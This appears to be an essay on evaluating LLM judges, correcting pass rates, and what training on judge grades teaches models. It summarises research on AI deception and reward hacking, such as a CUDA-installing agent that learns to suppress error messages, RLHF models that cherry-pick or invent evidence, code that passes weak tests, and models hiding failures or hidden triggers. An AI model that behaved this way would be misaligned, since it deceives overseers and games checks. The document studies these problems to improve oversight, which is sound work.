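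The judge should grade these cases with the same information it will have in use, because a team that tests it with the reference and then deploys it without one will overestimate how well it grades. Guerra and colleagues gave their judges answers known to be correct. The judges rated 97.5% of these answers 4 or 5 out of 5 when they had the reference, but only 73.3% when they did not. The average ratings of correct and wrong answers were 3.3 points apart with the reference and 1.6 points apart without it.

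### Plant faults that the judge can and cannot see

Planted faults should include some that don't change what the judge sees, such as a skipped eligibility check when the judge reads only the reply, and some that do, such as an invented promise in the reply. Paired discrimination should be about zero for the first kind. If it is clearly higher, something such as a file name or a formatting difference has probably revealed which cases are faulty. For the second kind, a low score means that the judge missed evidence it was shown.

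Planting a fault can also create clues that real faults lack. In 75 of the faulty runs that Mohammadi made, the agent refunded the full order total while its reply still stated the authorised amount. A judge that read the steps could catch the mismatch without knowing the refund rules. When a model ran the desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded. After planting a fault, the team should therefore make a second version in which the rest of the output fits the fault.

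The judge's explanation needs checking as well. Mohammadi's larger step judge detected 257 of 300 planted faults but named the wrong type for 74 of them. A reviewer would still receive those cases but could look for the wrong problem.

The team should also check that a flag has an effect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic release check did not fail any of the conversations.

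The judge had recorded many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The release check didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Planting a fault in the agent and following it through to the release decision would have exposed these gaps quickly.

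### Remove or swap the evidence

This test changes the evidence but not the output. In the second-floor example, a judge that uses the passages should flag the reply when given the original passages and accept it when given the passages without the prices. If it gives the same verdict both times, either the passages are not affecting its decision or it cannot read them well enough.

Removing all the relevant evidence shows how often a judge decides without it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with material written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of them. In the four set-ups tested, 63% to 81% of such verdicts matched the correct label, and most were the same as the set-up's verdict with the proper evidence. The judges presumably relied on what they had learned in training.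 An ordinary accuracy test would make these verdicts look evidence-based, but a judge has no such knowledge to rely on when a claim is about a private contract.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) instead changed the value that the reference named as correct. The judges had to decide whether an agent had passed the right value to a tool. After the change, all four judges accepted right values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong ones 20 to 58 points more often on two benchmarks.

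Lee and colleagues found the opposite, that judges often failed to follow a reference that contradicted their training data. The results may differ because that data can cover a famous goalkeeper but is unlikely to cover one argument in a tool call. Neither result is safe to assume, so a team should test swaps on its own material.

The swapped-in values have to be plausible. On a third benchmark, the researchers generated the wrong values by rule, and the judges behaved differently than on the first two. Even without a reference, the judges had accepted at most 11% of those values, so the values were probably too easy to reject.

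### Allow "cannot tell" and count it separately

Suppose a judge accepts 120 of 200 answers, flags 30 and marks 50 "cannot tell". The pass rate is 85% if the undecided answers count as passes, 80% if the team leaves them out, and 60% if they count as failures. The team should report all three counts and have people who can see the evidence check a sample of the undecided answers.

Judges use this option less than they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose labels include "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of them, although the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it. They made the same mistake about as often when the evidence was insufficient.

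This error occurred even when confidence was high. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence generally refuted the claim but qualified that refutation for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

When Xu asked two of the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims where they had earlier picked a side. Asking separately whether the material settles the question may therefore help, but it is not a full solution, since having judges break the claim down themselves still left many errors and led them to call some one-sided evidence conflicting. These rates all depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu did not complete an independent check of those labels.

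The "cannot tell" option does not help with every hidden fault. When the model skips an eligibility check, its reply looks exactly like a proper one, so the judge has no more reason to answer "cannot tell" than for the matching reply without the fault.

### Correcting a pass rate

The tests give error rates, which a team can use to estimate how many answers are really right. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *p* the observed pass rate, *s* the share of right answers that pass and *w* the share of wrong answers that pass. The earlier formula for the share of outputs that a judge flags also works for passes:

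*p* = *s a* + *w* (1 − *a*).

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*p* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval.

The table works through an invented comparison of two models.

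| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 82% |
| Right answers that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 60% | 75% |
| True accuracy | (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 57% | (0.82 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 35% |

Model B has the higher pass rate but is much less accurate. Its wrong answers might be more fluent, or more of them might contradict a source the judge never sees. If the team measured the judge's error rates only on Model A and applied them to both models, it would estimate Model B's accuracy at 63% and keep the wrong ranking. The team therefore has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

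Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but by the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*s* − *w* was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded the true difference, but it ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

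The correction divides by *s* − *w*, so it is unstable when that difference is small and undefined when it is zero. The release check for the coffee agent passed every conversation, so *s* and *w* were both 1, and its pass rate could not be used to estimate how many conversations were faulty.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in use. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge as a limitation that this assumes the rates are the same throughout.

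Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the human grades. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen answers from Model B and accept 35%. The judge accepts 80% of those 200 and 82% of all Model B's answers. The basic method adds the difference between the judge's two rates to the human rate, for an estimate of 35 + (82 − 80) = 37%. A refinement called PPI++ gives that difference less weight if the judge is poor. Fiedler's formula sets the weight at about 0.3 here, which makes the estimate 35.6%.

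In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, which was too high. The method also needs checked answers that represent the full set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the older correction still works when the checked answers have a different mix of right and wrong from the full set, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. This matters when a team deliberately collects extra wrong answers to measure *w*.

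### How many cases to check

Even a large correction may be too uncertain to use. If the judge has graded so many answers that *p* is almost exact, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[ *a*² *s* (1 − *s*) / *m*ₛ + (1 − *a*)² *w* (1 − *w*) / *m*ᵥ ] / (*s* − *w*),

where *m*ₛ is the number of right answers that people have checked and *m*ᵥ the number of wrong ones. With 100 of each per model, the invented accuracies are 57% ± 14 points for Model A and 35% ± 29 points for Model B. That is too uncertain to show which model is better. The team would need a little over 200 of each kind per model, or more than 800 human checks in all.

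Having people grade 200 random answers from each model would work better than using the judge, and would give margins of error of about 7 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than human grades alone, given the same number of human checks. Their condition implies that a judge equally good at passing right answers and rejecting wrong ones must be right at least 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

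A check that finds no errors is also stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If people check *n* independent cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases checked without finding an error | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

(Mohammadi's 3.6% for 100 clean runs comes from a slightly more cautious interval.)

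Only the faulty answers count toward a judge's recall. If 5% of answers are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 faults. A judge that catches all 10 could still have a true recall of only 74%. To show that recall is above 95%, the judge would have to catch 59 faults without a miss, which takes about 1,180 random answers. Planting faults is an easier way to get 59, but the result then supports the claim only for the kinds of fault planted.

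The cases also need to be independent. A hundred answers about the same five contracts provide less information than answers about a hundred contracts, because a judge that misreads one clause may get every answer about it wrong. For this reason, the study of scientific reviews calculated its uncertainty by resampling whole papers, not individual pairs of comments.

### When the informed judge is wrong

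The first test can mislead because the informed judge also makes mistakes. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator decided whether source documents supported 492 sentences from summaries. Judges that also saw the sources disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the dataset. If a blind judge made no errors and the informed judge was wrong on 10% of cases, the two would disagree on those cases, and a careless team would blame the blind judge for all of them.

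The choice of informed judge can also change the result of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested how models answer questions that their supplied material only partly covers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one model scored 0.10 higher than another. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded the same responses, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

Human graders are not a perfect standard either. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers graded the same law-exam answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

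Disagreement between the two judges is not an error rate, but regrading is still useful, mainly because it shows people which outputs to check. Suppose the blind and informed judges disagree on 45 of 300 outputs. People with the evidence should settle all 45, then check a random sample of the 255 on which the judges agree. If they find 3 errors in a sample of 60, there are probably about 13 among the 255. Without that sample, the team would learn nothing about the errors that both judges make.

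With planted faults and known cases, the team knows the right verdict before any judge sees the case, which avoids most of the problem. For other cases, human checkers should record their own verdicts before seeing either judge's, as the annotator in *Averaging Bias* did.

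## Using the grades to revise or train a model

A team can use its judge's error rates to correct a pass rate only while those error rates stay the same, and training a model to earn passes changes them. Model A in the previous section was right 57% of the time, and its judge passed 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Suppose half of the wrong answers contradict themselves, and the judge passes 30% of those. The other half contradict only a source the judge never sees, and it passes 90% of those. Training that rewards passes could replace the first kind of wrong answer with the second without making any answer right. The pass rate would rise from 80% to 93% while accuracy stayed at 57%, and a team that still used the old error rates would estimate accuracy at 94%.

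Training has selected for answers that the judge grades inaccurately, so the judge now sees more of them, even though it is no worse than before at grading any given answer.

### What training learns from a partial view

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on grades. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training adjusts the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what this procedure teaches an agent when the people comparing its runs see only part of what it did.

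Write *s* for everything that happened in one run and *G*(*s*) for the run's true return, which is its total value by the judge's own standards. The judge, here a person, sees only the observations *O*(*s*), such as a log. From these the judge forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)), the probability that the run was really *s*′. The run's apparent return is the value the judge expects under that belief:

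*A*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′),

where the sum covers every run that could have happened. The judge prefers run *s* to run *t* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β[*A*(*s*) − *A*(*t*)])), so the choice becomes more predictable as the difference grows. (The constant β sets how consistent the judge is.)

The training procedure assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats *A* as if it were *G*. With enough comparisons, it learns *A* up to a constant, and the trained agent maximises the average apparent return.

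On any run, the judge overestimates the agent's work by max{0, *A*(*s*) − *G*(*s*)} or underestimates it by max{0, *G*(*s*) − *A*(*s*)}. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with one that is truly best:

- In deceptive inflation, the average overestimate and the average apparent return both rise. The agent looks better partly because the judge overrates it more.
- In overjustification, the average underestimate and the average true return both fall. The agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but the work suffers. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

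The theorem covers cases where the truly best behaviour does not look best, and the best-looking behaviour is not truly best. It states that the trained agent must then show at least one of the two failures. The proof is short:

1. On every run, apparent return minus true return equals the overestimate minus the underestimate. The same holds for the averages.
2. Moving from the truly best agent to the trained one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the overestimate minus the underestimate must rise.
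3. Either the overestimate has risen or the underestimate has fallen.
4. If the overestimate has risen, the higher apparent return makes this deceptive inflation. If the underestimate has fallen, the lower true return makes it overjustification.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a single judge with fixed values, and observations fully determined by what happened. It also assumes that the judge's belief depends only on the observations, not on knowledge of how the agent has changed in training. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the judge's choices optimistic, since real people make further mistakes. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

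### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and a further penalty *r*, here 1 point, if it hides the failure. It can hide errors by ending the command with a short suffix that discards error messages.

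If the agent hides the errors and the installation fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. A judge who assigns probability *q* to a hidden failure values this log at (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−5) = 1 − 6*q*.

The table gives the average returns in two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, even chance of success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
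|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and show any errors, but training selects the agent that hides them. The judge overestimates that agent by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. Training selects the honest attempt only if *q* is above 5 / (5 + *r*), which is 83% here.

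When success is unlikely, the agent should stop. But the judge is so suspicious of a short log that the trained agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points. If the judge were less suspicious, the agent would hide its errors instead. When the chance of success is below one in three but above zero, stopping never looks best to the judge, however suspicious it is, because an attempt with hidden errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a message that CUDA is installed.

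### When knowing the judge's beliefs helps

A learner that knew the judge's beliefs could try to work backwards from *A* to *G*. Lang and colleagues show that such a learner could not rule out a change to the returns exactly when the change comes from altering the rewards of individual states and leaves the value of every possible log the same. They call the set of such changes the ambiguity, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the table of beliefs and **Γ** adds up state rewards into returns. If the set contains only zero, the learner can recover the true returns up to a constant.

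Ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only their average return. Returns of 11 for both fit the feedback, but so do returns of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for success without suppression. A learner that settled on the second pair would keep hiding errors. This happened when the researchers gave a learner the correct beliefs in the even-odds case.

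In their other example, an agent installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy prints nothing when it installs successfully, so if the log mentions only Python, the agent may have installed NumPy or may have stopped after Python. If the judge assumes NumPy was installed, ordinary training produces an agent that skips it and still gets credit for installing it. A judge that assumes the agent stopped leads to an agent that prints long logs the user doesn't want.

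A learner that knows the judge's beliefs can avoid both. It can first calculate the value of stopping after Python from three runs whose logs are unambiguous:

value of Python, then a visible NumPy failure − value of that failure alone + value of doing nothing.

Suppose this comes to 1 point. If the judge values the ambiguous log at 5.5 points and is 90% sure it means NumPy is installed, then the silent installation is worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6 points. The learner can therefore rank the silent installation above stopping, although no log distinguished them.

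Knowing the beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, while ordinary training never did. The researchers attribute one of those three results to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

### Objections to the theory

In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors, the host Daniel Filan questioned whether "deceptive" is the right word when the definition depends on the judge's beliefs. If a robot opens a fridge and a confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the house, the robot seems innocent. Emmons replied that the definition deliberately leaves out what the agent knows or intends. The definition fits the ordinary meaning best when training selected the behaviour because of the false belief, for example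 if opening fridges earned the robot better ratings.

The comparison with a truly best agent is also questionable, because that agent might keep people unusually well informed, and an ordinary agent that informs them less could then count as deceptive. Emmons said the team had considered allowing any reference agent but feared that a poor choice would make the definition misleading. He also believed the theorem would no longer hold if any reference agent were allowed. The proof supports this belief, because its second step depends on the true return falling.

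Filan rather liked the idea of a robot that makes an effort to keep him informed, so he asked how much overjustification matters. Emmons did not see it as a new danger. It is a drawback of distrusting an agent one cannot watch, and whether to accept it depends on how much harm a hidden failure would do.

Improving the judge's beliefs would help only up to a point. If the judge always knew the true return, neither deception nor overjustification would occur, but even a perfect reasoner cannot see into a room without a camera. The right level of suspicion also depends on the agent that training will produce. Filan pointed out that a judge could be wrong either way, because one who expects deception may get an agent that overjustifies, and one who expects none may get an agent that deceives.

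The theorem adds the direction of the error to the identical-views argument. Training pushes the model towards runs that the judge overrates and away from runs that it underrates. Emmons thinks that the same trade-off appears whenever something maximises how good the work looks, even without RLHF. A team that tries several agents and keeps the one its judge rates highest would face it too.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody has a probability in mind for every possible run of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly the judge thinks each is present. The paper gives the example of a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching on video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner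 that knew these evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could attribute their approval to grasping.

One can work out the true returns from the feedback if the judge's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Suppose a judge assumes that every refund followed an eligibility check. "Refund paid" and "check done" then always go together in the judge's mind, so one can learn only their combined value from the feedback. Showing the judge a few full records in which the agent skipped the check would separate the two.

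Lang and Forré also show that the learner does not need the judge's exact list of features. A richer list works if a linear translation turns it into the judge's list in a way that fits the judge's beliefs, and if the beliefs on the richer list still vary enough. They suggest building the richer list from a large model's internal representations, but their work is theoretical and they have not tried this. Emmons proposes the simpler experiment of asking a language model what a person would believe after seeing the log, then giving its answer to the reward learner along with the run.

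### Evidence from trained models

In the best-known experiment, from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. One was to answer questions about the long stories in QuALITY and argue for the answer. The other was to write programs, with a reward for passing each program's two simplest tests. People then checked the outputs, with three minutes for each answer, while they had the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

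| Task and reward | Change in approval | Checkers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed others.

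*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the original study's code never gave the reward models the stories. The model in training received only the opening of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have identified correct answers. In the paper's rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

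They then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, gave both models the full story, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but does not by itself explain why it got worse in the original set-up. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

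In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen's team defends withholding the story. They argue that real raters lack the time to check long articles, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. That describes many graders fairly, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention that the story was withheld. The experiment is weak evidence about RLHF with a well-informed reward model. It is more relevant to teams that train against a judge without the source, although they would normally let the model being trained read it.

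*Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues more broadly that training of this kind can leave models indifferent to the truth. The results it lists include unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Both are hard for a judge to penalise without seeing the source.

### Revising after a blind judge's complaints

A judge's reports can do harm even without training, if a model revises its answer in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using a program or an answer key rather than a judge to score the revisions. The datasets were IFEval, which contains instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, HaluEval's questions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

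| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| "Revise", with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| What the program or answer key found wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, when the model revised its answers using the blind judge's reports, they scored 17 points lower than when it was simply told to revise. However, this judge had not seen the instructions at all, and few deployed judges lack that much information. If a user asks for a reply entirely in lower case, for example, a judge that doesn't know this may well complain about the missing capitals.

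The model fixed nearly as many unmet requirements with the reports (90) as without them (98). But it broke 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 without a report. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of revision, 71% after two and 68% after three. Acting only on the most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss from 10 points to 4 in a separate run.

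Kumar and colleagues also tried a milder restriction, in which the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements about format, length and wording. This resembles a deployed system whose operator keeps such rules in a separate prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points when the model revised using the judge's report, but rose by 6 when it revised without a report.

The question-answering loop is also realistic, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. The loss there was small, at 3.7 points, and indistinguishable from the 3.0 points lost in the control, which had no report. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the loss was 7.3 points, and 6.3 and 6.7 in two repeats. A blind judge's reports may therefore do some harm themselves, but the margins of error still overlap with the control's.

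Revision is risky even without a misleading report. On arithmetic problems, when the model was told only to revise, it made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work against an instruction by rereading it, but has nothing more to check a finished calculation against, so it starts changing right answers. They have not tested this explanation.

### Informed feedback and checks by program

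Giving the judge the evidence removed most of the harm but did not guarantee a benefit. On IFEval, scores with Gemini's informed reports were about the same as with no report. Claude Haiku's informed reports raised scores on all three datasets, by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. Showing the judge only some of the requirements also helped. In a test with Gemini, a random 63% of them turned a 12-point loss into a 4-point gain, compared with a 5-point gain when it saw all of them.

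The accuracy of a judge's complaints seems to matter more than their number. On IFEval, the methods fixed similar numbers of requirements and differed mainly in how many they broke. Kumar and colleagues noticed this pattern only after a different prediction had failed, and their later tests of it compared just three methods at a time. Still, the pattern suggests that a team should check how often a judge's complaints are right before letting a model act on them. A judge with good recall and many false alarms may be useful for choosing which answers people review but harmful in an automatic loop.

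Reports of what the program or answer key found wrong gave the best results with Gemini, but they came from the same source that scored the revisions, so those results are roughly the best that perfect feedback could achieve. An ordinary program can miss errors. Wen and colleagues used a program with two simple tests as their programming reward, and their models learned to pass the tests without writing more programs that worked. The eight rules that caught skipped eligibility checks at Mohammadi's refund desk could not detect an invented promise, so training an agent on those rules alone would not discourage it from inventing promises.

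A team that trains a model on grades from a judge or a program should therefore reserve some checks for measurement only. It should also measure the judge's error rates again after training.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

The agent usually has information that the judge cannot see, such as whether it ran the eligibility check. Researchers at OpenAI have studied "confessions", in which a model receives an explicit reward for reporting its own failures. A team might hope that such reports would expose agents' false claims of success.

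Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, left out that reward. They took a small model that often admitted failure at an arithmetic puzzle and trained it 20 times in the same way, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, could move the share of failures admitted from 19% to 85%.

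After training, ten of the 20 models admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten admitted it less often, so training did not consistently teach them to hide it. Two models with the same test scores may differ greatly in how trustworthy their reports are, so a team has to measure separately how often each model admits failure after every training run.

An explicit rule can make a behaviour much more stable. When training gave no rule for when to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles also reduced the variation in admissions. This lowered the solve rate of the smallest models, though a larger one improved slightly. These results come from small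 models solving puzzles that a program can check, so the percentages may not carry over to a customer-service agent.

A model can sometimes report a behaviour that its developers have not spotted. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examined a model as it learned to answer in French whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The rate at which the model reported this behaviour stayed near zero until it had learned the behaviour, then rose above 50%. The timing suggests that the reports reflected what the model did rather than what its training data contained. At that rate, though, a model's failure to report a hidden behaviour would be poor evidence that it has none.

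Rewarding self-reports brings back the original problem, because a judge that sees only the reply and the report cannot tell whether the report is true. If the judge rewards every report that sounds candid, the agent may learn to confess to trivial faults and keep quiet about serious ones.

The team therefore needs to compare a random sample of reports with the full record. Suppose it audits 5% of runs, and admitting a skipped check lowers the agent's score by 1 point. Honest reporting then gives a higher average score only if the penalty for a false report exposed by an audit is more than 20 points. If the team instead scores the report separately, so that an admission doesn't lower the agent's score, any penalty for a false report is enough in principle. The audits can cover only what the record contains, and the agent can report only faults it has detected. An agent that mistakes an invented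 promise for company policy will not report it as a fault.
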